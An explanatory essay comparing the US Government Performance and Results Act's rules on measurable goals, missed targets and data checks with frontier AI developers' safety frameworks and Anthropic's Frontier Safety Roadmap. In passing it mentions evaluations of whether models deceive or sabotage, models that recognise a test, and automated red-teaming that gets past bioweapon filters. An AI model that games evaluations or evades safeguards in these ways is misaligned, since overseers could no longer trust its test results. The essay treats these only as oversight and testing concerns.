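# Requiring AI developers to publish safety goals and explain missed targets: lessons from the US Government Performance and Results Act

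## How US agencies report on their goals, and what AI safety frameworks are

The Government Performance and Results Act (GPRA), a 1993 US law, requires federal agencies to set measurable goals, publish their results every year and explain in writing each goal they miss. An AI company's safety framework describes how it will assess and respond to severe risks from its models, such as help with making biological weapons. Congress imposed GPRA on agencies whose budgets it controls. AI companies began writing safety frameworks voluntarily, though some laws now require them.

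US agencies' reporting on their goals and AI developers' safety frameworks rest on much the same premise, that outsiders can more easily hold an organisation to account once it has publicly stated what it intends to do. US agencies have worked on that premise for about three decades, long enough to leave a record. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have done so only since 2023. How far the agencies' experience applies to AI developers depends first on what each publishes.

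### The federal reporting cycle

The 1993 act was the first to require most agencies to set goals, measure performance and report the results, as the Congressional Research Service notes in its overview for legislators, *Changes to the Government Performance and Results Act (GPRA)* (2012). Each agency now publishes three documents on its website.

An agency publishes a new four-year strategic plan in the February after a president's first year in office, after consulting congressional committees and seeking outside groups' views. The annual performance plan turns the strategic plan's broad aims into performance goals, each a stated level of performance to reach in a given fiscal year (October 1 to September 30). It comes out with the agency's budget request, normally in early February, so legislators can read the agency's goals alongside its request for funding. For each goal, the agency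 names the indicators it will use and an official, the "goal leader", who is responsible for the result. The annual performance report then compares the agency's results with its plan.

Agencies phased in this reporting gradually. Some ran pilot projects in fiscal 1994 to 1996, and the first reports covered fiscal 1999. The GPRA Modernization Act of 2010, which became law in January 2011, tied strategic plans to presidential terms, moved more of the reporting online and gave a larger role to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs agencies' budgets. Congress amended the law again in December 2024, removing a series of escalating steps that applied when an agency missed a goal year after year.

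The 2024 amendments also corrected a drafting error. Since 2011, the law had required the annual report to come "no less than 150 days" after the end of the fiscal year. Read literally, this made day 150 the earliest date allowed. The Congressional Research Service assumed in 2012 that legislators had meant a deadline. The current wording, in the U.S. Code's *Agency performance reporting*, is "not later than".

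This example uses invented figures to show the calendar for a goal of reducing homelessness among veterans. In February 2026, the responsible agency publishes a strategic plan that includes the goal. The same month, it publishes a performance plan for fiscal 2027 with a target of no more than 30,000 homeless veterans at the yearly count, down from 33,000. The number of homeless veterans is an outcome measure because it records an effect on the world. The agency may add an output measure, which counts what the agency itself does, such as giving rent support to 20,000 veterans.

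Fiscal 2027 begins on October 1, 2026. Large agencies choose a few of their goals as two-year priorities, and if this is one of them, the agency's head and deputy must review progress every quarter. The next performance plan comes out in February 2027. Since each plan covers both the current year and the next, the agency can still revise the goal four months into the year. The year ends on September 30, 2027 with a count of 31,500, and the agency has missed its goal.

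The agency has until February 27, 2028, 150 days after the fiscal year closed, to publish its report and make it available to OMB. The U.S. Code requires it to compare 31,500 with 30,000 and show results for the five preceding years. It must explain why it missed the goal and either give plans and a schedule for reaching it or explain why the goal is impractical and recommend what to do about it. It must also describe where the count comes from, how staff checked it and what its limitations are. The agency must reassess its current plan, for fiscal 2028, in light of the miss, although nearly five months of that year will have passed by the deadline. Only federal employees, not contractors, may draft the report.

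Comparing 31,500 with 30,000 does not show whether the program worked. As the Congressional Research Service points out, an economic downturn can change such a number regardless of what the agency does. A program evaluation is meant to answer the harder question of whether fewer veterans are homeless than would be without the program. The agency must summarise in its report any evaluations it completed that year.

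OMB oversees agencies most directly. It decides how many priority goals each agency will have, sets further goals that cut across agencies, and runs Performance.gov, the website that gathers the plans and reports. It may also exempt agencies that spend $20 million a year or less. Congress can use the results when it writes budgets and laws, but GPRA does not require it to. The act also gives no one outside government the right to sue over a breach, so an agency that explains a missed target badly may have to answer to OMB and Congress, but not to a court.

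The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, periodically reviews how the whole system is working but does not certify every annual report. In its fifth such review, *Government Performance Management* (2025), GAO reported making 114 recommendations since the 2010 rewrite. It had closed all 53 that were addressed to agencies, 51 of them because the agencies had carried them out. The 18 that remained open were all for OMB, which supervises the agencies' goals. Among other things, OMB had named its 2022 cross-agency goals several months after the statutory date and had left out two of the five management areas that the law lists.

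### Where safety frameworks come from and what they contain

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published the first AI safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The original version included a pledge to pause if safeguards were not ready in time. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar documents, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was the second company to publish one, in December 2023. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was the third, in May 2024, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

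Four days after Google DeepMind published its first version, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed initially, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and they agreed on what it would contain. Each company would assess the risks of its models before and during deployment. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it. It would also explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds and say what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

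The signatories also agreed to assign responsibility internally for meeting these commitments and to be open about how they do so, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. The commitments are voluntary. They set a date for publishing a framework but do not require companies to report each year on how well they have kept to it or to explain a breach.

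The resulting frameworks differ more in vocabulary than in structure. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve of the frameworks, from companies as different as Meta, the South Korean internet firm Naver and the chipmaker NVIDIA.

A framework usually begins with a short list of risk areas. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI chose these areas itself and left out other risks. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced that version, reports that the company moved political persuasion to its other policies.

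For each area, the company defines one or more capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI uses two. A model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the "Critical" level if it could open new ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and in April 2026 it added another kind, tracked capability levels, in certain domains (Google DeepMind, 2025, updated post). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its lowest threshold for weapons at the ability to significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it.

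The company runs evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. These test what the model can do, and sometimes how it behaves when it has a chance to deceive or sabotage. If the model has reached the threshold, the company adds safeguards. Some restrict what users can get from the model, such as automatic filters that block requests about pathogens. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without any filters.

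The last usual part of a framework is governance, meaning who decides and who checks. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk assessment, then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board. About once a year, an outside firm is to review whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether the outcomes were good. Google DeepMind's arrangements are looser, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, which calls the new governance section thin and says the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment.

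Companies change their AI safety frameworks often. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, is the ninth version in under three years. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, dated April 17. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and the company was rewriting it by August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) also published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new legal requirements, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. An agency that finds GPRA inconvenient has to persuade Congress to amend it, whereas at Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit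 Trust.

### Conditions and dates

In an AI safety framework, a company mostly promises to take certain actions if a model has certain capabilities, whereas a US agency uses its performance plan under GPRA to commit to reaching a target by a set date.

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This finding met the condition for stronger safeguards in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The model's abilities determined when the safeguards had to be ready, and no plan had set September 2026 as the deadline.

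Conditions suit a technology whose next abilities nobody can schedule, but deciding when a condition has been met can be difficult. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research itself. The threshold is met if one of its models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, which is a ninefold gain (3 × 3). Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

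On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a share prospectus that it had met this threshold (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company based this decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. In an assessment dated a day earlier, it had concluded that its newest released model had probably not met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, but that readers cannot assess the basis of the decision because some of Anthropic's forecasts are not public. In the veterans example, by contrast, anyone can check whether 31,500 exceeds 30,000.

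The "then" side can also fall short of a firm commitment. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans alongside more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. It writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For automated research, its own plans include ambitious security projects and comprehensive logs of its critical AI-development work.

Anthropic publishes one document that resembles a GPRA performance plan, its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026), which lists safety goals with target dates. One goal was to build, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its filters on chemical and biological weapons that would do at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward program for such discoveries. The company marked this goal complete on October 6, 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*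 (2026) reports that the company's automated system had matched or beaten the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. An agency would report a goal in much the same way, with a date, a test and a result. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes another dated goal, for a policy on the speed of AI development.

The roadmap makes the two kinds of promise more alike, but differences remain. Anthropic calls its entries public goals and "not hard commitments", and it alone decides which goals to set and when to change them. It promises to discuss in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, any goals it fails to meet. The most important promises, about what happens when a model becomes dangerous, are still conditional, and they are harder to report on than a dated goal. To report on the veterans' goal, the agency needs to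 make one comparison, on a date known in advance. To report on its cybersecurity promise, OpenAI would have to establish when Astra reached the Critical level and whether the stronger safeguards were working by then.

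## Setting goals specific enough to be missed

An agency has to explain a missed goal only if someone can tell that it missed. GPRA therefore regulates how agencies word their goals (31 U.S.C. § 1115). In its report on the 1993 bill, the Senate Committee on Government Affairs argued that federal managers were at a disadvantage without clear goals and information on results, and it expected the bill to help them set "realistic, measurable goals for future performance".

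### What section 1115 requires

The plan that an agency publishes by the first Monday in February must cover every program activity in its budget, meaning each portion of a budget account. The text published by the U.S. Government Publishing Office requires the plan's goals to "define the level of performance to be achieved" in the current fiscal year and the next. In the veterans example, a pledge of no more than 30,000 homeless veterans at the fiscal 2027 count would meet this requirement, but a pledge to reduce homelessness would not, because it gives neither a level nor a year.

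Goals must also take an "objective, quantifiable, and measurable form". The three adjectives overlap, but on an ordinary reading each adds a requirement. A goal is quantifiable if a number can express it, and measurable if the agency can obtain that number. A target for how many veterans an agency keeps from becoming homeless is quantifiable but not measurable, because nobody can count the veterans who would have become homeless without the agency's help. A goal is objective if two people with the same figures must agree on whether the agency reached it.

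One number seldom describes a program well, so the plan must contain a balanced set of performance indicators, according to GAO's *Agency performance plan*. These can cover efficiency, outputs and outcomes. Suppose the agency gives rent support to 20,000 veterans, as planned, and the count still comes in at 31,500. The output indicator shows that staff did the work, and the outcome indicator shows that the work was not enough or that something else pushed the number up. Using several indicators also makes it harder to improve one figure by letting everything else get worse.

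Besides naming a goal leader for each goal, agencies must plan for their major management challenges, such as long-running problems with IT. For each challenge, they must set goals, indicators and milestones, and name the official responsible for solving it (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2011). Milestones suit work that can't be usefully measured until it is finished. For example, an agency replacing its payment software might set one date for signing the contract and another for sending the first payments.

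If an agency decides, in consultation with OMB, that it cannot feasibly express a goal in measurable form, OMB's director may authorise an alternative form. According to OMB.report's *The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 (31 U.S.C. 1115)*, the agency then writes separate descriptions of "a minimally effective program" and "a successful program", or uses another form that the director approves. The wording must be precise enough for an independent person to determine accurately whether the program fits it. With two descriptions, a program can succeed, fall short of the minimum or land in between. An agency that cannot describe success in any form must state why.

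An agency revises a goal through its next annual plan. Under the 1993 act, as the Congressional Research Service explains, that plan covered only the coming year, but since the 2010 rewrite it has also covered the year in progress. In February 2027 the agency in the veterans example could therefore loosen its fiscal 2027 target from 30,000 to 32,000 and later report 31,500 as a success. By February 2028 it would be too late, because that year's plan covers only fiscal 2028 and 2029. Section 1115 does not itself require the agency to give a reason for the change, although anyone can compare the two plans. Changing the broader aims in the strategic plan takes more work, because the agency has to repeat its consultations and hear both majority and minority views in Congress.

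### A goal with a date but no target

OMB, which supervises other agencies' goals, failed these tests with one of its own. In August 2022 it set seven priority goals that cut across agencies. One covered customer experience, meaning how people fare when they deal with the government. For that goal, OMB stated that all "high-impact service providers" would have staff with the required talent and skills by September 30, 2024, the end of the fiscal year.

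In July 2025, GAO found that nobody could assess progress towards this goal, although it sounds specific, with a deadline and "all" as a numerical target. OMB had not specified which changes in talent and skill it wanted or how it would measure them. A provider could have claimed to comply whether it had one trained designer or fifty.

GAO had earlier criticised OMB for irregular updates on its cross-agency goals, and OMB responded by publishing progress every quarter from April 2023 to April 2024. Frequent reporting did not solve the problem, because the goal still had no defined end point. GAO recommended that OMB set quantitative targets and time frames for the improvements it expects, with related performance measures. OMB had not commented by the time GAO reported. The goal looks fairly easy to fix in this case. OMB could have listed the posts that each provider had to fill and counted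 how many providers had filled them by the deadline.

### Three sentences from AI developers

The same questions apply to any promise, including one in an AI safety framework. Does it give a date or a condition? Does it describe a result? Could someone outside the company find out whether that result happened?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy says, "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." An outsider can test this, since a gap of seven months between two reports would be a miss. But it is an output goal, so Anthropic could publish every report on time while the risks grew. The policy's commitments on safeguards are harder to test. Anthropic promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as rigorous as they are now, and lists the main elements, such as automatic filters and rewards for people who find ways around them. An outsider would notice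 if the company ended the reward program, but probably not if it weakened a filter somewhat.

Google DeepMind's framework states that it "will be reviewed at least once a year". This sets a frequency, but the review is internal and goes to the company's own governance bodies. The company "may" then update the framework, so outsiders could not tell a year with a review and no changes from a year with no review. So far there has been little doubt that reviews take place, because the version list in *The Frontier Safety Framework* shows four versions between May 2024 and April 2026, never more than nine months apart.

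The most important rule in that framework covers deployment. Once a model reaches a critical capability level for misuse, the company may release it if "we assess" that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. Google DeepMind lists what it will consider, including how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model and whether rival models with weaker safeguards can already do the same things. It does not say how much risk is acceptable. The company would break the rule as written only by releasing a model it had itself judged too risky.

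OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It adds, "We’re working on a framework to codify these practices." That promise has no date, so nobody will ever be able to say that OpenAI missed it. The company's May 2026 promise to update its Frontier Governance Framework as models and legal requirements develop has the same problem.

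OpenAI's main document, the Preparedness Framework, has a standard much like Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's announcement of the current version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* credits the new version with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, but objects that the passages on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework falls short of a real commitment. "Sufficiently", like "required" in OMB's description of skills, refers to a standard that the reader cannot look up.

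All three companies describe in some detail what a model would have to be able to do to cross a threshold, but they are much less exact about the safeguards that should follow. They mostly promise that the safeguards will be adequate and decide for themselves what counts as adequate. METR's comparison of twelve frameworks shows which components they share, but a framework can contain every component without making any commitment that an outsider could show the company had broken.

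### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's Roadmap is the closest voluntary counterpart to a federal performance plan. Anthropic set the first goals on February 19, 2026, five days before the version of its policy that requires a Roadmap took effect. The Roadmap began with eight goals, each with a target date. Anthropic says it made the goals public because many of them need several departments to work together, which a public promise helps to force, and because it hopes other developers will publish their own.

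| Goal | First target date | What Anthropic had recorded by October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security research projects | April 1, 2026 | Started two, then set follow-up goals and declared those complete |
| Write an internal report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | Finished it on March 29; set no further goal |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risks | July 1, 2026 | Declared the goal fulfilled on July 8 |
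| Check systematically that training follows Claude's constitution | October 1, 2026 | Reworded the goal on July 10; retired it on October 19 |
| Outdo outside participants at getting past its own filters | January 1, 2027 | Completed it on October 6 |
| Investigate attacks with little or no human involvement | January 1, 2027 | Still open |
| Keep and analyse central records of all critical AI development | January 1, 2027 | Still open |
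| Make a broad set of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Still open; added two areas |

Anthropic's goal of getting past its own filters comes closest to what section 1115 requires. Anthropic said in advance that its internal method had to produce findings "more substantial in aggregate" than those of the outsiders in its reward program. It later reported success, with figures a reader can follow. Its automated system won 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other, across eight questions and three generations of filters. The system needed 24 to 48 hours, whereas the reward program had taken weeks to months.

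Even here, the result is narrower than the goal, because Anthropic set the goal for filters on chemical and biological weapons but reported a comparison only for the biological ones. Anthropic itself also judged the findings to be more substantial, and it has promised a fuller account without giving a date.

The goal on Claude's constitution went worse. The constitution is a public document in which Anthropic describes the character and principles it wants its models to have. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the original wording of finished or altered goals, shows that this one had four parts: keeping the published constitution current, running an oversight process over a representative sample of the company's training data, assessing each major model's behaviour, and "thoroughly" testing the company's own arguments that its models are safe.

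Anthropic changed the first part in July. It had promised to update the public text within 90 days of a relevant internal change. The 90 days now start when it deploys a model trained on the changed text. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it makes the deadline later, since a company normally changes the text before it deploys a model trained on it.

On October 19, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the whole goal. It reported that it had kept the constitution up to date and assessed its models, but had tested its safety arguments less extensively than it intended. It also said it had stopped running the oversight process routinely because the process found nothing that existing reviews had missed. This account is fairly candid, but it leaves open whether the company missed the goal, partly because it never set a test for "thoroughly". A federal agency would have had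 to record the goal as met or unmet.

In April, Anthropic set a target of May 15 for the first phase of a research project on working under extreme security, such as on networks cut off from the internet. This phase was to produce an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. On May 5, the company moved the deadline to September 30, saying it wanted the people on the project to work on its broader security improvements first. The Roadmap gave the new date as September 15 for the next 12 weeks, until Anthropic corrected what it called a typing error.

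In October, Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project's goal. Staff had built a prototype and an inventory of controls, but had prioritized other work over simulating physical security, which was also part of the project. Anthropic had not defined "broadly achieved" in advance. When it set the goal in April, it could have written descriptions of minimal and full success, as GPRA's alternative form requires, and then reported which the project had reached.

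Four of the eight original target dates have passed. Anthropic declared three of those goals complete and retired the other. None of the 12 entries in its public log records a miss. This may reflect a good year's work, but the log would look much the same after a mediocre year, because the company chooses both the wording and the grade. As a small example, Anthropic logged its policy proposals goal as fulfilled one week after the target date had passed, and the entry does not say when it published the document that fulfilled the goal.

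Several of the goals are also easier to complete than their subjects suggest. Anthropic promised a report on data retention, followed by either a new goal or an announcement that there would be none. It finished the report three days early and announced on May 5 that it would set no new goal. It had started a major project on the subject and did not think the project needed a public deadline. Anthropic kept its promise, but outsiders cannot tell from this whether its retention practices became safer. Like most of the Roadmap's goals, this was an output goal. The closest to an outcome goal is a long-term aim, with no number or date, that released models should only rarely commit egregious violations of the constitution in real use.

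Measured against section 1115, the Roadmap has dates for its goals but names no individual responsible for any of them. Anthropic withholds parts of it from the public to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers, though full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can read all of it. In its summary of the broad security goal, the company aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements but gives no percentage.

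In other respects Anthropic does more than section 1115 requires. It gives a reason for each substantial change and keeps the old wording public. For several goals, it also stated its confidence beforehand. It was "highly confident" of finishing the data retention report and had "moderate confidence" in the work on getting past its filters. Readers can use these statements to judge how ambitious a goal was, which they often have to guess when reading federal plans.

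Critics and supporters disagree about how much this is worth. Zvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain, because Anthropic promises good arguments for safety but judges those arguments itself. GovAI hopes other companies will adopt roadmaps too, but worries they will use Anthropic's looser policy as an excuse to weaken their own without adding anything in return. Judging by the first eight months, the Roadmap has made Anthropic's changes of plan visible, and it works best where the company wrote down a test before it started.

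### Fixed targets in a fast-changing science

AI developers have a serious objection to federal-style targets because they do not yet know what to aim for. Anthropic writes in its policy that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be needed. Google DeepMind expects to choose some safeguards only when a model reaches the relevant level, based on the threats at that time.

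Experience gives this some support. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold safety margin, measured by the scale of training, between the models it tested and dangerous ones. In the policy's published history, Anthropic (2026) records that by October 2024 it had found that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence, and had fallen back on observation and rough estimates. The number was precise, but nobody could measure it. The oversight process for training data is a milder case. Had the October target bound Anthropic strictly, staff would have gone on running a check that, by the company's account, found nothing new. (A check can also find nothing because it is not sensitive enough, and outsiders have no means of telling which explanation is right.)

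On balance, GovAI favors flexibility. It would rather a company be honest about its constraints than keep written commitments it will not follow.

The objection applies less to some promises than to others. A company that doesn't know how dangerous its next model will be can still name a date for a report, a responsible official or the person who will check the result. Under GPRA, a performance goal covers only a year or two, and the agency can revise it every February. If the science changes quickly, that is a better reason to set short-lived targets than to set vague ones.

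The alternative form suits goals that really cannot be expressed as a number. Congress included it in the original 1993 act, when research agencies had the same difficulty because they could not schedule discoveries. The National Academies' *Evaluating Federal Research Programs* reprints the provision in full. An AI developer could describe its filters on questions about biological weapons in the same way. The filters might count as minimally effective if outside testers could get past them only by finding a new method for each question, and as successful if the testers found no working method within an agreed period. The company could write both descriptions without setting a percentage or knowing in advance which methods people will try.

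Google DeepMind already does something similar for the security of its model weights. For each critical capability level, it recommends a security level based on a published scale from RAND, a research organisation. If a model could automate the work of any of Google's teams that improve AI, for example, the company recommends level 4, which may include isolating the weights and hardening data centres. An outside auditor could check whether the company's defences match RAND's description. But Google DeepMind also allows itself to proceed if it "otherwise" judges its security adequate, for instance because its defences match what other companies do for similar models. Under that exception, falling short of level 4 would not count as a miss.

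An agency needs authorisation from OMB's director to use the alternative form, and its description has to allow an independent judgement of whether the goal was met. Under a voluntary framework, the company alone decides that a number is infeasible, chooses the words that replace it and judges whether it has lived up to them. One of Anthropic's newer goals is to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies, including who pays them, what they may see and what protects their independence. Such evaluators could judge whether the company had met its goal, provided that it had first written down what success would look like.

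## Checking the results that are reported

A precise target is of little use if the reported result is wrong, and agencies mostly produce their own figures. GPRA requires an agency to disclose enough about its data so that readers can judge how reliable they are, but it does not require anyone outside the agency to confirm the figures before the agency publishes them.

### Five disclosures about data

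Section 1116(c)(6) of title 31 of the U.S. Code requires an agency to describe how it ensures that the data behind its results are accurate and reliable. The agency must state how it verified and validated its figures, where the data came from, how accurate they need to be for their intended use, what limitations they have at that level of accuracy, and how it compensated for those limitations if it had to.

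GAO's *Managing for Results* (2015) defines verification as assessing whether data are complete, accurate, consistent and timely, and validation as assessing whether they suit the performance measure. Suppose that in the veterans example, volunteers in each city count homeless veterans on a single night. Staff verify the total of 31,500 by looking for cities that sent no figures and for people counted twice. To validate it, they ask whether one night's count is a good measure of homelessness, since it leaves out a veteran who spent that night on a friend's sofa.

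How accurate a figure needs to be depends on how people will use it. According to GAO, OMB's guidance contrasts a drug trial, where lives depend on precision, with decisions about a program's outreach, where rougher figures may do. The accuracy needed also depends on how close the result is to the target. The agency in the example missed by 1,500. If the count could easily be off by 2,000 in either direction, the agency can't be sure that it missed, though the same error would hardly matter if the count had come to 45,000. To compensate for such errors, the agency could recount a sample of cities and estimate how many veterans the volunteers had overlooked.

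### The Transportation Department's data appendix

The Department of Transportation published most of this information about a decade before the law required it. For each measure, an appendix to its fiscal 2001 report gave the scope, source, limitations, statistical issues, verification and validation, and comments. Cochran, McTigue and Richardson (2002) gave the department the highest mark of 22 agencies for its data in *3rd Annual Performance Report Scorecard*, but they judged only what agencies disclosed and did not check the figures.

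An entry from the previous year's edition, which GAO's *Performance Reporting* (2002) reproduces, shows how useful such detail can be. The measure was the number of people injured on the roads per 100 million vehicle-miles. The department estimated injuries from crash reports at 60 sites, and miles from about 4,000 places that count traffic continuously. It warned that the sample could support only national figures, that its numbers for 2000 were preliminary, and that the injury count had a standard error of 5.1%. (A standard error is the typical gap between an estimate from a sample and the true value.)

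A reader can use that percentage to judge how much the department's result meant. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department's 2000 Performance Report/2002 Performance Plan* (2001) gives the injury rate for 2000 as 119, against a target of 116. An error of 5.1% in the injury count would move the rate by about six (119 × 0.051), twice the amount by which the department missed its target. The data therefore could not show whether the true rate was above or below 116, or whether the roads had become safer since 1999, when the estimate was 120.

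Figures for deaths do not have this problem because they come from a census of fatal crashes, not a sample, as the Federal Highway Administration's *FHWA Fiscal Year 2001 Performance Plan* (2000) explains. But a department can't always choose the better kind of source. Much of the Department of Transportation's data came from outside the department, which said it took known biases into account but might have little influence over the data's quality.

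The entry on injuries would not fully meet the standard of the current law. It does not state how accurate the rate needed to be, and it mentions only in general terms that highway officials tried to reduce differences between the states' estimates.

### How often agencies explained their data

The Reports Consolidation Act of 2000 required each agency head to assess the completeness and reliability of the agency's performance data in a transmittal letter at the front of the annual report. GAO found that only five of 24 large agencies did so in the first year: the Departments of Energy and Labor, the Federal Emergency Management Agency, the National Science Foundation and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The other 19 discussed data quality elsewhere in their reports, at least to some degree. Transportation was one of the 19, despite its appendix, so leaving the assessment out of the letter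 did not necessarily mean poor disclosure.

A statement did not guarantee good data either. Agencies also had to disclose any material inadequacies in their data, and none of the 24 reported one. At 11 of them, the inspector general, an internal auditor independent of the agency's managers, had raised concerns about performance data. The Department of Labor said it had no material inadequacies, but its inspector general listed the quality of program and cost data among the department's more serious challenges. OMB staff objected that a problem raised by an inspector general is not always a material inadequacy. GAO agreed, but replied that none of the 11 agencies' reports addressed whether these problems were material inadequacies.

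OMB's definition of reliability was easy to satisfy. It suggested that agencies treat data as reliable unless managers refused to use them or showed "a marked reluctance" to do so. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported that its managers used the data in their normal work and concluded that the data passed this test. Managers may well avoid figures they know to be bad, but they can rely for years on a wrong figure that nobody has checked.

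Congress added the five disclosures to GPRA when it rewrote the act in 2010. In 2015, GAO examined 23 priority goals at six agencies, about a quarter of all such goals, and found all five disclosures for only three, all from the Department of Homeland Security. The department disclosed, for example, that its average time for handling complaints about travel screening excluded days spent waiting for travellers' documents. The Department of Labor instead referred readers to a signed statement that its data were "complete and reliable", and its officials told GAO they had not been fully aware of the requirements.

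All six agencies eventually did what GAO recommended, but some took a long time. Agriculture and Interior did not publish the missing explanations for their priority goals until 2022, and their annual plans and reports did not refer to these explanations until 2023.

### What inspectors general and GAO add

An inspector general can check how an agency produced a number it reported. In 2001, a House committee chairman asked inspectors general to review their agencies' most significant measures. The Department of Transportation's goal for 2000 was to have no more than 248 runway incursions, which are incidents on a runway that create a risk of collision, but it reported 431. The true number may have been higher, because the department's inspector general had found in earlier audits that air traffic controllers had not reported some incursions and that the aviation agency had left others out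 of its database.

A related measure covered cases where controllers let two aircraft get too close together. Some facilities recorded these errors automatically, while others relied on controllers to report their own mistakes. The inspector general also warned that a new system for analysing the errors might raise the reported number even if the actual number stayed the same. An AI developer that counts safety incidents would have the same problem, because better monitoring will find more of them.

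These reviews have limits too. Of the figures for deaths in truck crashes, the inspector general wrote, "We have not validated the data."

GAO went further in an audit of how long agencies take to grant security clearances. These figures go to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and are not GPRA reports, but agencies have targets to meet there too. For *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), GAO examined 305 statistics on seven agencies from one quarter of fiscal 2024, recalculating them from individual case records where it could, and found that 63% were inaccurate or incomplete.

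One mistake affected about 95% of clearances across the government. The targets covered the average time for the fastest 90% of cases, so the Defense Department agency that runs most background investigations should have removed the slowest 10% once, by total time. It also removed the slowest 10% within each stage, which made every stage look quicker. One agency's average for the first stage was calculated as 28 days instead of 36. For Defense Department contractors, the error made a missed target appear to have been met.

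The investigating agency had used this method since fiscal 2020 and corrected it only for fiscal 2025. During those years, the intelligence office told agencies that submitting figures meant acknowledging that they were accurate, but it did not require agencies to do anything to support that. A description of the data's sources would probably not have exposed the mistake, because finding it required redoing the calculation from the case records. Even then, GAO could not tell whether the records were accurate.

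### The same disclosures for an AI safety test

AI developers publish many of their test results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. When a company concludes that a model is below a capability threshold, readers need much the same information as when an agency reports meeting a target.

| Disclosure | Transportation's injury rate | A dangerous-capability test |
|---|---|---|
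| Verification and validation | Staff reviewed the data at six months, nine months and year's end | Someone rescores a sample of answers; specialists judge whether the tasks resemble real misuse |
| Source | Crash reports from 60 sites and about 4,000 traffic counters | The model version, the tasks, the tools the model had, and who ran the test |
| Accuracy needed | Not stated | Enough to tell the result apart from the threshold |
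| Limitations | Sampling error; no figures for single states | Few attempts, too little effort to bring out the model's ability, or a model that recognises the test |
| Compensation | Work to reduce differences between states' estimates | More attempts, stronger tools, or safeguards that start well below the threshold |

Sample size is the easiest limitation to report. Suppose a company will add safeguards if a model can complete 40% of a certain kind of hacking task, and the model completes 12 of 40 test tasks, or 30%. If the test tasks are a random sample, the standard error is about 7 percentage points (the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 40). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 44%, so the company could not rule out that the model is over the threshold. With 400 tasks and the same success rate, the interval would shrink to roughly 25% to 35%.

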